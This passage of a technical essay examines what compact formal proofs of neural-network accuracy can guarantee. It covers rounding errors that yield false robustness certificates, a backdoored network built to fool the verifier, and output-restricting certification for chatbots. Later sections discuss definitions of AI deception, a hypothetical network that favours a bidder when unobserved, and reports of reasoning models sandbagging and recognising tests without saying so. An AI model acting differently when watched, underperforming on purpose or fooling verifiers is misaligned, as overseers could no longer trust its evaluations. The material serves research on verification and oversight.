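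*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a simple example of such a property failing. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their neurons, never decreases as its input grows, but its 32-bit floating-point version sometimes does.

For accuracy, it is enough to show that rounding changes the model's answer on less than a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the sequences. One could prove this by bounding how far rounding can move the logits, then counting the sequences on which a shift of that size could erase the right answer's lead. In the Max-of-4 models, this lead is usually several units, while rounding errors should be far below a thousandth, so $\varepsilon'$ is probably tiny.

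The brute-force proof doesn't need $\varepsilon'$, because it counts the answers that the program gives on a real machine. Those counts are well above the cubic bounds, so rounding is not a practical concern for the program the group ran. This check can't be done for the models that take twenty numbers. The group could only estimate their accuracy from a sample, so a guarantee for the running program would depend on the two missing proofs.

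### False certificates for verified networks

Researchers who certify local robustness have studied rounding in more detail. A single misclassified input within the certified distance refutes a local certificate.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a program meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and took 32 certified images for each. They then adjusted the brightness of the images until the certificates only just held, and looked for counterexamples under five versions of the PyTorch code that runs the network. They found counterexamples for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and code.

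All five versions used the same weights, and each was tested on 64 images. Of the 82 failures, 32 came from the version that uses a faster but less precise method of calculation, and 8 came from the most resistant version. The failure rate therefore ranged from an eighth to a half, depending on which code ran the network. Jia and Rinard recommend that anyone who offers such a guarantee state which implementations it covers.

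These borderline images were chosen to expose the problem. A cruder method can avoid it by leaving some slack. CROWN, for example, is a verifier that overestimates how much the output can change. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the borderline versions. Compact proofs also contain a lot of slack, which might cover the rounding.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether slack is enough. Murray tested a formally verified certifier, built by Tobler and colleagues, that calculates without rounding and uses an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. On three normally trained image networks, at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image. False certificates existed for specially chosen inputs, but only at distances at least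 70,000 times smaller.

The result changed when Murray altered the networks' weights by adding large terms that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors on a computer. The network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the networks that classify clothing and colour photographs, 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates were false. These counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some false certificates. The certifier could not detect the change because it examines the network only in exact arithmetic.

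Rounding can cause much larger discrepancies than these. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a small network with two possible answers, one of which is hidden by rounding inside the verifier. MIPVerify missed the hidden answer in all 8,500 variants they tried, with each of three solvers. They also showed that such a network can be attached to a normal one as a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the output when a particular pattern appears in the input. The combined network passes verification just as the normal one does. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

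An accuracy bound is less fragile than a local certificate. One extra error in the Max-of-4 domain lowers accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points, so a few borderline sequences would hardly matter. This reassurance depends on the weights coming from ordinary training. $Q$ covers every possible set of weights, but only in exact arithmetic, and someone who chose the weights deliberately might be able to make $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon'$ large. A regulator that accepted certified bounds from developers with a reason to cheat would need proven values for both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$.

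Murray's solution resembles the chain of inequalities above. He keeps the limit for exact arithmetic and separately proves how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones. The resulting certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. It certifies slightly fewer images than before on most of the networks he tried. The loss was larger for colour photographs, but extra measurements before deployment recovered most of it.

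This supports the view of Gross and colleagues that the gap can be closed, but Murray's method does not apply directly to their models. It covers simple feed-forward networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, whereas a transformer's attention uses exponentials, which a computer has to approximate.

Several of the sub-cubic proofs bound an error using the largest singular value of a matrix, which a computer can only approximate. If the computed value is even slightly too low, the bound is no longer valid. Murray approximates the value from above and proves that the result is never too low, even after rounding.

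Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the numbers a network can use. If every activation is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight is a multiple of another, each sum of their products is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If a computed sum is off by less than half that product, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum, so every implementation gets the same result. For a transformer, the exponentials in attention would also need an exact rule that all implementations follow.

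### Checking the proof

$Q$ is a written mathematical argument, and $C$ is a PyTorch program. Gross told Filan that both could be done in a proof assistant, but the group had not done this. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Gross is a developer of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Effort is a likely reason the group didn't use one, since his paper notes that any verification project takes a lot of work regardless of its size.

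The first benefit of machine checking is that it would catch mistakes in $Q$. The appendices contain long arguments about the worst order of tokens and the worst combination of errors, and a missed case in any of them could invalidate the bounds that depend on it. A proof assistant's kernel would reject a proof that omitted a case, even one that human readers might overlook.

It could also establish that the code matches the argument. In the earlier example, the maximum is 50, the last token is 7, and 47 of the 50 checks succeed, so the code should certify $3 \times 47^2 = 6{,}627$ sequences. A bug that required only one of the two smaller tokens to pass its check might give $3 \times 47 \times 50 = 7{,}050$. The resulting bound would look plausible, but even if $Q$ were flawless, it would be about a different procedure from the one that ran.

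The brute-force results give some protection against such slips, because a bound above the measured accuracy would reveal an error. But the cubic bound is on average 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so an overstatement smaller than that gap could go unnoticed. Comparing the certified set with the brute-force results sequence by sequence would be a stricter test. Neither check is possible for models with too many inputs to run them all, which is where a compact proof is most needed.

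The published proofs leave out the traces of running $C$, so anyone checking a bound has to rerun the group's code and trust that code, PyTorch and the processor. With a formal proof, a reader could trust the proof checker's kernel instead. The group would accept any proof system in which checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. In some systems, including Rocq, a short proof can take a long time to check, so for those the group would count the steps of the check instead of the length of the proof.

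Murray's recent work illustrates how much of this is practical. He formalised his theory in Rocq, adding only standard facts about matrix norms as assumptions. He developed the formal proofs with the help of AI systems, then checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself. Much of the appeal of machine checking is that a reader who trusts the kernel can concentrate on what the theorem states without following every step. But the certifier Murray ran in his experiments is a separate Python program, which he has not formally verified.

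Even a fully checked proof depends on its assumptions. Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier did its own arithmetic exactly but still issued false certificates, because its correctness theorem assumed that the network used exact arithmetic too. A proof assistant would correctly have accepted that theorem, but people have to establish separately whether the assumption fits the network in use.

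### Changes to the weights or the machine

A certified bound applies only to one specific set of 8,320 weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes those weights. So does quantisation, which stores them with fewer digits to save memory and time. After either change, the bound no longer applies, even if the model seems to behave as before. A certificate should therefore identify the exact we` file it covers, and a user should be able to confirm that the running system has loaded that file.

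Renewing the bound takes little compute, because only $C$ has to run again. Gross and colleagues report that the cubic version finishes in under two minutes even for models that take twenty numbers. Renewal can work well, since the same procedure gave similar cubic bounds for the 151 models.

However, those models all had the same design and training recipe, and the group found that they work in much the same way. Fine-tuning might change how a model finds the maximum. The new bound could then be close to zero, and someone would have to study the new weights and design another proof. Even if the method stayed the same, the sub-cubic proofs would need a new search for gaps, because the best gaps depend on the weights.

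Some forms of quantisation round the numbers passed between steps to a coarse scale, as well as the weights. A program quantised this way no longer computes the four-line formula that $Q$ analyses. Running $C$ again would not be enough, because $Q$ would also have to allow for the extra rounding.

Moving a model to a different processor or software library changes the rounding but not the weights or the formula. The exact-arithmetic theorem still holds, so $C$ does not need to be run again, but the limit $\varepsilon'$ on the difference between the exact model and the running one must be established again. Zombori and colleagues point out that whoever submits a network for verification may also control the order in which the deployed version does its additions. A proof that allowed for any order of addition would still hold after most changes of machine, but its $\varepsilon'$ would be larger.

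## What does the certificate say about inputs outside its domain?

The certificate does not cover inputs outside its domain. The theorem bounds the model's average accuracy over a fixed set of inputs, so two models that give the same answers on that set have the same true accuracy, even if they differ on every other input. This matters little for the Max-of-4 model, because almost every input it can accept is in the domain, but it is a serious limitation for language models.

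### The edge of the Max-of-4 domain

The matrices $E$ and $P$ have no row for the number 64 or for a fifth position, so the model cannot process either. Gross and colleagues therefore describe the domain as all valid input sequences. Even an attacker could only choose inputs that the proof covers.

Shorter sequences are a small exception. Code for this type of transformer usually accepts three numbers as well as four and returns an answer at the third position. The theorem concerns only the answer at the fourth position, so it doesn't apply to these shorter sequences.

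Most of the trouble would come from the program around the model. Suppose a user enters 70, 12, 5 and 30. The program could reject the 70, or it could clip it to 63, in which case the model outputs 63. A poorly written program might keep only the last six binary digits, which turns 70 into 6, and the model then outputs 30. In the last two cases, the model correctly finds the largest number it received and the theorem still holds, but the user gets a wrong answer.

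A few lines of code can prevent this by rejecting any input other than four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The check is short because it is obvious whether an input belongs to the domain.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the model's answer is used. Suppose the model returns the largest of four temperature readings, each from a different room, and the building's heating switches off whenever that reading passes 25 degrees. Three rooms could freeze even if the model is correct every time, because the heating should have been controlled by the smallest reading.

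### Why language models are different

A language model also accepts a finite set of inputs, at least up to its maximum length. In the interview with Filan, Gross used 50,000 as a typical vocabulary size. With 100 positions, enough for a paragraph of text, the number of possible sequences is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

There are too many sequences to check one by one. A compact proof might avoid checking each one by grouping them, but the theorem would still need a weight for each sequence and a rule that defines the right answer.

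Uniform weights would be useless because nearly all of these sequences are gibberish. We can roughly estimate the share that are plausible text from perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A model the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model of 2019) typically has a perplexity of 25 on web text, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. That gives around $25^{100} \approx 10^{140}$ plausible texts of 100 tokens, or one in every $10^{330}$ sequences. Better models have lower perplexity, which makes the estimated share even smaller. A model could therefore fail on every text that anyone would ever write, and its accuracy under uniform weights would hardly change.

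The opposite problem arises if the task is to predict the next token. When all sequences are equally likely, the earlier tokens carry no information about the next one, so no model could be right more than once in 50,000 attempts on average.

A useful distribution would weight prompts by how likely people are to send them, but nobody has a formula for that. A company can keep logs of past prompts, but new users, new events and attackers will produce prompts not in the logs. Statistical generalisation bounds don't solve this, because they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

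Gross and colleagues note that even a brute-force proof can sometimes cover an infinite domain, provided that the domain is compact (a technical condition) and a computer can calculate the weights. Unlimited computing power would therefore still leave us without a formula for real use. We would also still lack an exact rule for the right answer, since most prompts to a chatbot have many acceptable replies.

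### Declaring a list of prompts

When no formula defines the domain, a certificate can cover an explicit list of prompts and make no claim about any others. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for a GPT-2-sized model with 144 attention heads. The task is to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, either single or double. The specification compares only the logits of those two tokens, so it could hold even if a third token had a higher logit than both.

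Somani first looked for a suitable circuit in the trained model, meaning some of the network's components and some of the connections (edges) between them. Somani tested each candidate circuit by ablation, setting every contribution from outside it to zero.

The failures at this stage show that a circuit can be right on every listed prompt and still fail on others. On a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected on 512 prompts failed on 1 of 256 new ones. For quotation marks, a 17-edge circuit selected on 768 prompts failed on 1 of 512 new ones. The new prompts were generated without reference to the model, so they were not chosen to make the circuits fail.

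Somani then combined the 768 and 512 prompts into a fixed list of 1,280 and built a circuit to be exact on that list. This meant changing the model in several steps:

- The model already used simpler attention and activation functions than GPT-2. Further training removed all 25 normalisation steps, which rescale vectors between layers and are hard to verify because they involve division and square roots. The model's loss on web text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 3.1969 to 3.2056.
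- Short programs replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads. Each program selects tokens by their identity and position.
- A final round of training adjusted only the matrices that belong to those two heads and left every other weight fixed.
- A new search for a circuit dropped one of the two heads. The remaining circuit has three edges, leading from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the other program head, and from that head to the logits.

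The proof shows that this circuit chooses the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts and that irrelevant differences in their content do not affect the choice. Removing any single edge changes the choice for 640 prompts. The choice also stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the vector from which the circuit computes its logits. The whole check uses exact fractions and takes 67 seconds.

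Somani therefore verified a three-edge circuit inside a modified model. The proof does not cover the original model or the modified model as a whole. The modified model chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts, but this was measured rather than proved. It also has another way of doing the task, because it is still right on 1,256 prompts with both program heads removed. On a prompt outside the list, the circuit and the rest of the model might disagree, and the proof does not establish which would determine the model's output.

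Somani is careful about these limits, and the published record includes a failure that the solver found on an input outside the list. Somani also acknowledges that running the circuit is enough to compare its choices on the 1,280 prompts. The proof adds information about the mechanism and small internal changes, but it covers no more prompts than brute force would. If a system accepted only the listed prompts, it could use a table of 1,280 stored answers instead of a language model.

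### Certifying a neighbourhood of each input

A list of inputs covers more if each entry represents a region around it. Local robustness certificates do this for the outputs of image classifiers. Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to what happens inside a network.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image networks. Researchers usually test whether a circuit behaves like the full network by running both on sample images. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They use a verifier to try to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. They search for a circuit by removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

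They compared this search with a sampling-based search on handwritten digits, small colour photographs, traffic signs and runway images. Depending on the data, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. All the certified circuits did, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger. For the colour photographs, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for those found by sampling. But the certified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the sampling search.

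So an explanation that fits a set of images can fail on images that look almost identical. This is a good reason to want proofs about explanations, but the certificate only guarantees that the circuit agrees with the network, and only on images inside the neighbourhoods. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will make the same mistake.

Neighbourhoods are less useful for text than for images, because tokens are discrete and a prompt can't be changed slightly the way a photograph can be made slightly brighter. One could define a prompt's neighbours as all prompts that differ from it in one token, but a 100-token prompt would then have about 5 million neighbours, or about 12 trillion if two changes were allowed. Neighbouring prompts also often need different answers, because a change as small as "now" to "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

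*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with the vectors that represent the tokens. It lets every coordinate of every vector vary by up to $\varepsilon$ and calculates how far a head's attention scores could move. If no other token can overtake the highest-scoring one, that token is certain to receive the most attention from the head throughout this range.

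Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, that earlier research had classified as duplicate-token heads. When a word appears twice, such a head attends from the second occurrence to the first. On 60 sentences with a repeated name and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, they certified head 0.10 on all of them and head 0.1 on only one. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, head 0.10 passed on 95% of the sentences and head 0.1 on none. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$, both heads failed. Testing only the unaltered sentences would not have revealed how much more stable head 0.10 is.

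These regions are tiny, however. According to Zhang and colleagues, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest alternative. The region around a sentence therefore contains infinitely many combinations of vectors, but only the original sentence corresponds to text a user could type.

The group also tried larger regions in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Each region was spanned by five paraphrases of the same sentence, so it included different texts. Even across these paraphrases, the method often could not certify that an attention head's main target stayed the same. The certification rate was 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for another, depending on the set of paraphrases.

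The GPT-2 comparison concerns where first-layer heads attend, not whether the model's answer is right. For deeper layers, the method estimates one of its error terms from samples and multiplies the result by 1.5 or 2 as a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate is not a proof. They also derive a limit that needs no sampling, but on a small four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. Using it would make most certificates much weaker.

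### Enlarging the distribution

Gross and colleagues suggest a different way to handle unexpected inputs. If the people deploying a model know the distribution of inputs it will receive, they can prove a bound for that distribution. If they don't, they can prove a bound for a distribution broad enough to cover all the possibilities, including the inputs they fear.

The difficulty is that a good average over a broad distribution can hide poor performance on part of it. Suppose the feared inputs have a total weight of $\lambda$ in the broad distribution, and the certified bound is $b$. At worst, all the errors that the bound allows fall on the feared inputs. The guarantee for those inputs alone is then

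$$\text{accuracy on the feared inputs} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-b}{\lambda}$$

With $b = 0.95$, this guarantees only 50% accuracy when $\lambda = 0.1$ and nothing when $\lambda = 0.05$. To guarantee 99% accuracy on inputs that make up 1% of the distribution, the overall bound would have to be 99.99%, which is higher than the average true accuracy of the Max-of-4 models.

A separate bound for the feared inputs would avoid this dilution. Gross told Filan that such changes are easy because the proofs already treat the inputs case by case, but that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

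A larger domain also makes the proof longer, but compact proofs grow far less than brute-force proofs. Gross and colleagues found this when they trained 604 more models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. The table gives averages for each task, with the number of operations rounded to the nearest power of two. The accuracies are estimated from samples, except in the first row.

| Task | Possible sequences | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Accuracy |
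|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 64 | $2^{24}$ | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 99.92% |
| 5 numbers from 64 | $2^{30}$ | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 numbers from 64 | $2^{60}$ | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 99.88% |
| 10 numbers from 128 | $2^{70}$ | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | 88.2% | 99.72% |
| 20 numbers from 64 | $2^{120}$ | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 99.5% |

Increasing the sequence length from four numbers to twenty multiplies the number of possible sequences by $2^{96}$, but the cubic proof needs only about 16 times as many operations. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of operations by eight, because the proof's length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

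The bounds get looser at the same time. The share of sequences that the proof leaves uncertified rises from 4.7% for four numbers to 11.6% for twenty. The models become less accurate too, but their estimated error rate at twenty numbers is only about 0.5%, so most of the increase comes from looseness in the proof.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well a proof would work for unfamiliar inputs. Each row describes models trained for that row's task, not one model given a wider range of inputs. The longer sequences also pose the same problem as the short ones, and the models solve it in the same way, so the same division into cases keeps working.

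The inputs people fear are likely to differ from those in the domain. People fear them because the model may handle them differently, and a proof would then need new cases and a new explanation. Someone would also have to specify in advance the correct response to each one. A domain that included every possible sequence would cover even attacks nobody has thought of, but it would bring back the problem of $10^{470}$ sequences.

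Gross gave Filan an example of a possible modest saving for a large language model. A network treats two capitalisations of a word the same way in almost all cases, so a proof could merge texts that differ only in capitalisation. Even if the proof could merge all the tokens in the vocabulary into pairs, the domain would only shrink from $10^{470}$ to $10^{440}$. Gross expected that most existing explanations more complicated than this would completely destroy the bound. He also said that interpretability was nowhere close to showing for certain that a network will never do the thing someone is concerned about.

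### Limiting the output instead

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every prompt, by restricting what the system may answer. The goal is to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, so that an insurer's assistant, for example, does not give out recipes. "Domain" here means the subject of the answers, not a set of inputs.

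The system combines an ordinary language model with a guide, a smaller model trained only on text about the subject. The language model proposes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, with probability $L(y \mid x)$. The guide never sees the prompt, and gives the answer a probability $G(y)$ based on the text alone. The system returns the answer only if

$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then declines to answer.

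The guarantee follows directly. In a single attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the language model proposes it and it passes the test. The probability of this is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, because a more probable answer would fail the test. Over $T$ attempts, the probability is at most

$$T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

This limit does not depend on the prompt $x$, so no wording of the prompt can raise the probability above it. If the guide gives a 30-token recipe a probability of $10^{-100}$, then with $k = 2$ and $T = 10$ the system returns that exact recipe with a probability of at most about $10^{-81}$.

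The limit applies to one exact text at a time, and there are a vast number of possible recipes. The limits for all off-topic answers of 30 tokens add up to about $10^{19}$ times the total probability that the guide assigns to those answers. To guarantee that the chance of getting any such answer is below 1%, the guide's total would have to be less than about $10^{-21}$. Nobody can calculate that total without an exact definition of "off-topic", so in practice developers have to test the guide on sample texts.

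A stricter test lowers the limit but also blocks more of the useful answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an answer is true. If the insurer's assistant wrongly answers that a policy covers flood damage, the answer is still on topic, and the guide may well assign it a high probability.

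## Can an accuracy bound rule out deception and other unsafe behaviour?

An accuracy bound limits how often a model gives a wrong answer. Deception is a different kind of failure, because a speaker can deceive someone with a true statement or say something false by mistake. Any theorem about deception would need a precise definition of it, and researchers have proposed several.

### What deception requires

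Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This works well for sorting examples, but a proof needs more exact terms. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a stricter definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect in which agents make some of the decisions and try to maximise a score called utility. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a statement $\phi$ if:

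- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Belief and intention are both defined here in terms of behaviour. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ was false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the agent would do at least as well with the other policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway, it intended the outcome. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that this definition excludes misleading someone by accident, and that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it cannot influence.

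Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the other player sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The other player gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one.

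The signaller's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak, and the other player's best policy is to attack only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because the other player would attack. If the other player were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would do better to retreat and get 3 points. It therefore defends to avoid the attack, which satisfies the condition on intention. The other player falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since it acts as if this were true and would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because under this definition a belief must affect what an agent does, and this signaller defends either way. It therefore deceives the other player without making a false statement.

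The Max-of-4 theorem involves none of the elements in this definition. Its setting has no listener whose beliefs or decisions could depend on the answer, and the model has no goal that someone's reaction could advance. The theorem also doesn't compare what the model represents internally with what it outputs.

Such a difference could even arise by accident. The model nearly always attends most to the largest number, but copying fails for some numbers below about 7. On (3, 5, 2, 1), the model might attend mostly to the 5 and still output another number. Under the theorem, this would be an ordinary error, and it would be odd to call it a lie.

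Some researchers define deception without reference to intention. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model produces false or nonsensical content but gains nothing from anyone's response. Their definition still requires a receiver, a belief on the sender's side and a benefit, so an accuracy theorem would not cover deception under this definition either.

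If deception requires intention, a misleading output is not enough to establish it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a deceptive plan, but the system did not select concealment for its effect on the user.

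To find out whether a model conceals something because of the effect the concealment will have, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Shkolnikov did this with two models, each playing a trading agent that had used a secret tip. Both leaned more towards denying the tip when their manager did not know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The effects were 59 and 25 points when the questions were framed positively, but 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively.

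Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They compare the problem to judging a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Without a rule for labelling deception, nobody can write down the score $f$ that a theorem about deception would average.

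### Why accuracy does not reveal motives

Two models that give the same answers throughout the domain have the same true accuracy, however they compute them. Suppose two networks each receive four auction bids and a signal that is on when someone will check the result. The first network ignores the signal and names the highest bid. The second names the highest bid when the signal is on, but favours a particular bidder when it is off. If the signal is on for every input in the domain, the two networks have the same true accuracy.

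The two networks' certified bounds could differ, because $C$ works from the weights. But a smaller bound for the second network would show only that it was harder to analyse. A compact proof can also bound the effect of a component without explaining its purpose, as the cubic proof does with position. The part of the network that reads the signal could be one of these unexplained components. Gross's talk slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, list catching deception first among the ways interpretability might help with alignment. Someone studying the second network might discover what it does with the signal, but the proof's final inequality would not include that discovery.

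A model can also deceive inside the domain and still have high accuracy. In another game that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the signaller sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to the other player, who then bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right, but in a tenth of the rounds it can gain more if the bet is wrong. A signaller that lies only in those rounds is right 90% of the time, so a certified bound of 0.9 would hold. The other player should still follow the reports, because they are usually right. If the opportunity came up once in 10,000 rounds, accuracy would be 99.99%, and each lie would be just as deceptive.

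Hidden motives stop mattering if a proof covers every input the system can receive and establishes that each output is right. The auction network could still contain the part that favours one bidder. But if the proof covered every set of bids with the signal on and off, that part could never change the result. For this to work, three conditions have to hold:

- The proof must have no exceptions. No motive could change the answer on any sequence in the cubic proof's certified set, but errors among the remaining sequences could fall where they do the most harm.
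- Each input must have only one acceptable output. If a customer asks a chatbot to recommend a laptop, ten answers might be reasonable, and a system that always picked the same manufacturer could pass every check.
- The certified output must be the system's only effect on the world. A proof about the named bidder would not cover a program that also sent the bids to a competitor.

The Max-of-4 model meets the last two conditions and comes close to the first. It has no memory and receives only four numbers, so it cannot behave differently when someone is watching. A language model can, because its prompt often contains clues about whether it is being watched.

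### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss how it increased while the company was training its reasoning model o3. On alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as lying about completed work, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 2% of cases early in training. This rose to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the figure stayed at zero. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had reported the increase in September 2025. They also found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

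In one of the tests, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Signs of test awareness increased during the training under this rule, but not when the researchers reversed it so that a low score would block deployment. The rate of deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions on this test was 1.7% at the end of that training stage and 10.8% in the released model. The model's accuracy on a set of questions can therefore depend on the consequences the prompt gives for a good score.

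A drop in such reasoning is hard to interpret. On a test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases between the same two stages, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or not to write down its reasoning about being watched.

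More recent results suggest that models do sometimes recognise tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5, a newer model, that it shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put this into words.

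Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognised a test without saying so. They trained a model with 27 billion weights to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions but in only 5% of answers to harmful requests, even though both sets were tests. The group then tried three kinds of interpretability method without giving them any information about the symbol's meaning. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, although the group considers this an easy case in several respects.

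Despite these results, the networks may still contain information about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. But a classifier can distinguish two kinds of prompt without showing whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Models can also make the distinction when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that three leading models gave transcripts from one group of benchmarks an average probability above 0.83 of being tests.

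Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator's caution was reasonable, because test results alone can't establish whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) says it proves a formal version of this claim. For example, a model that scores 99% in tests could score 98% or 40% in ordinary use.

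A compact proof has an advantage over testing here, because $C$ works from the weights instead of questioning the model. Its result covers every input in the domain, whether or not the input looks like a test. A developer could define a domain that included both ordinary prompts and test questions, and a model that could tell them apart still could not get a bound above its true accuracy. But nobody has a formula that defines ordinary prompts. If the domain contains only a benchmark's questions, neither a proof of 99% accuracy nor a measured score of 99% shows how the model behaves on other prompts.

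### Which safety properties fit the theorem

The template of Gross and colleagues works with any exactly defined score on a model's input and output. The table applies the template to five properties people might want from a safe system. The examples in the last column are proofs of related but narrower properties.

| Property | Can one output be scored for it? | What the specification lacks | Example of a proof |
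|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful outputs | Yes, given an exact rule for harmful text | The rule, which may depend on who is asking and why | A limit on the probability of any one off-topic text |
| Robustness | No, it compares outputs for similar inputs | For text, a definition of changes that should not matter | Local certificates for small image classifiers |
| Honesty | No, it compares the output with the model's beliefs | A way to identify those beliefs | An exhaustive check for deception in two small games |
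| Staying within authorised scope | Only if the output shows every action and the permissions are fixed | A complete list of permitted actions and side effects | Proofs that ordinary software never reads past the end of an array |
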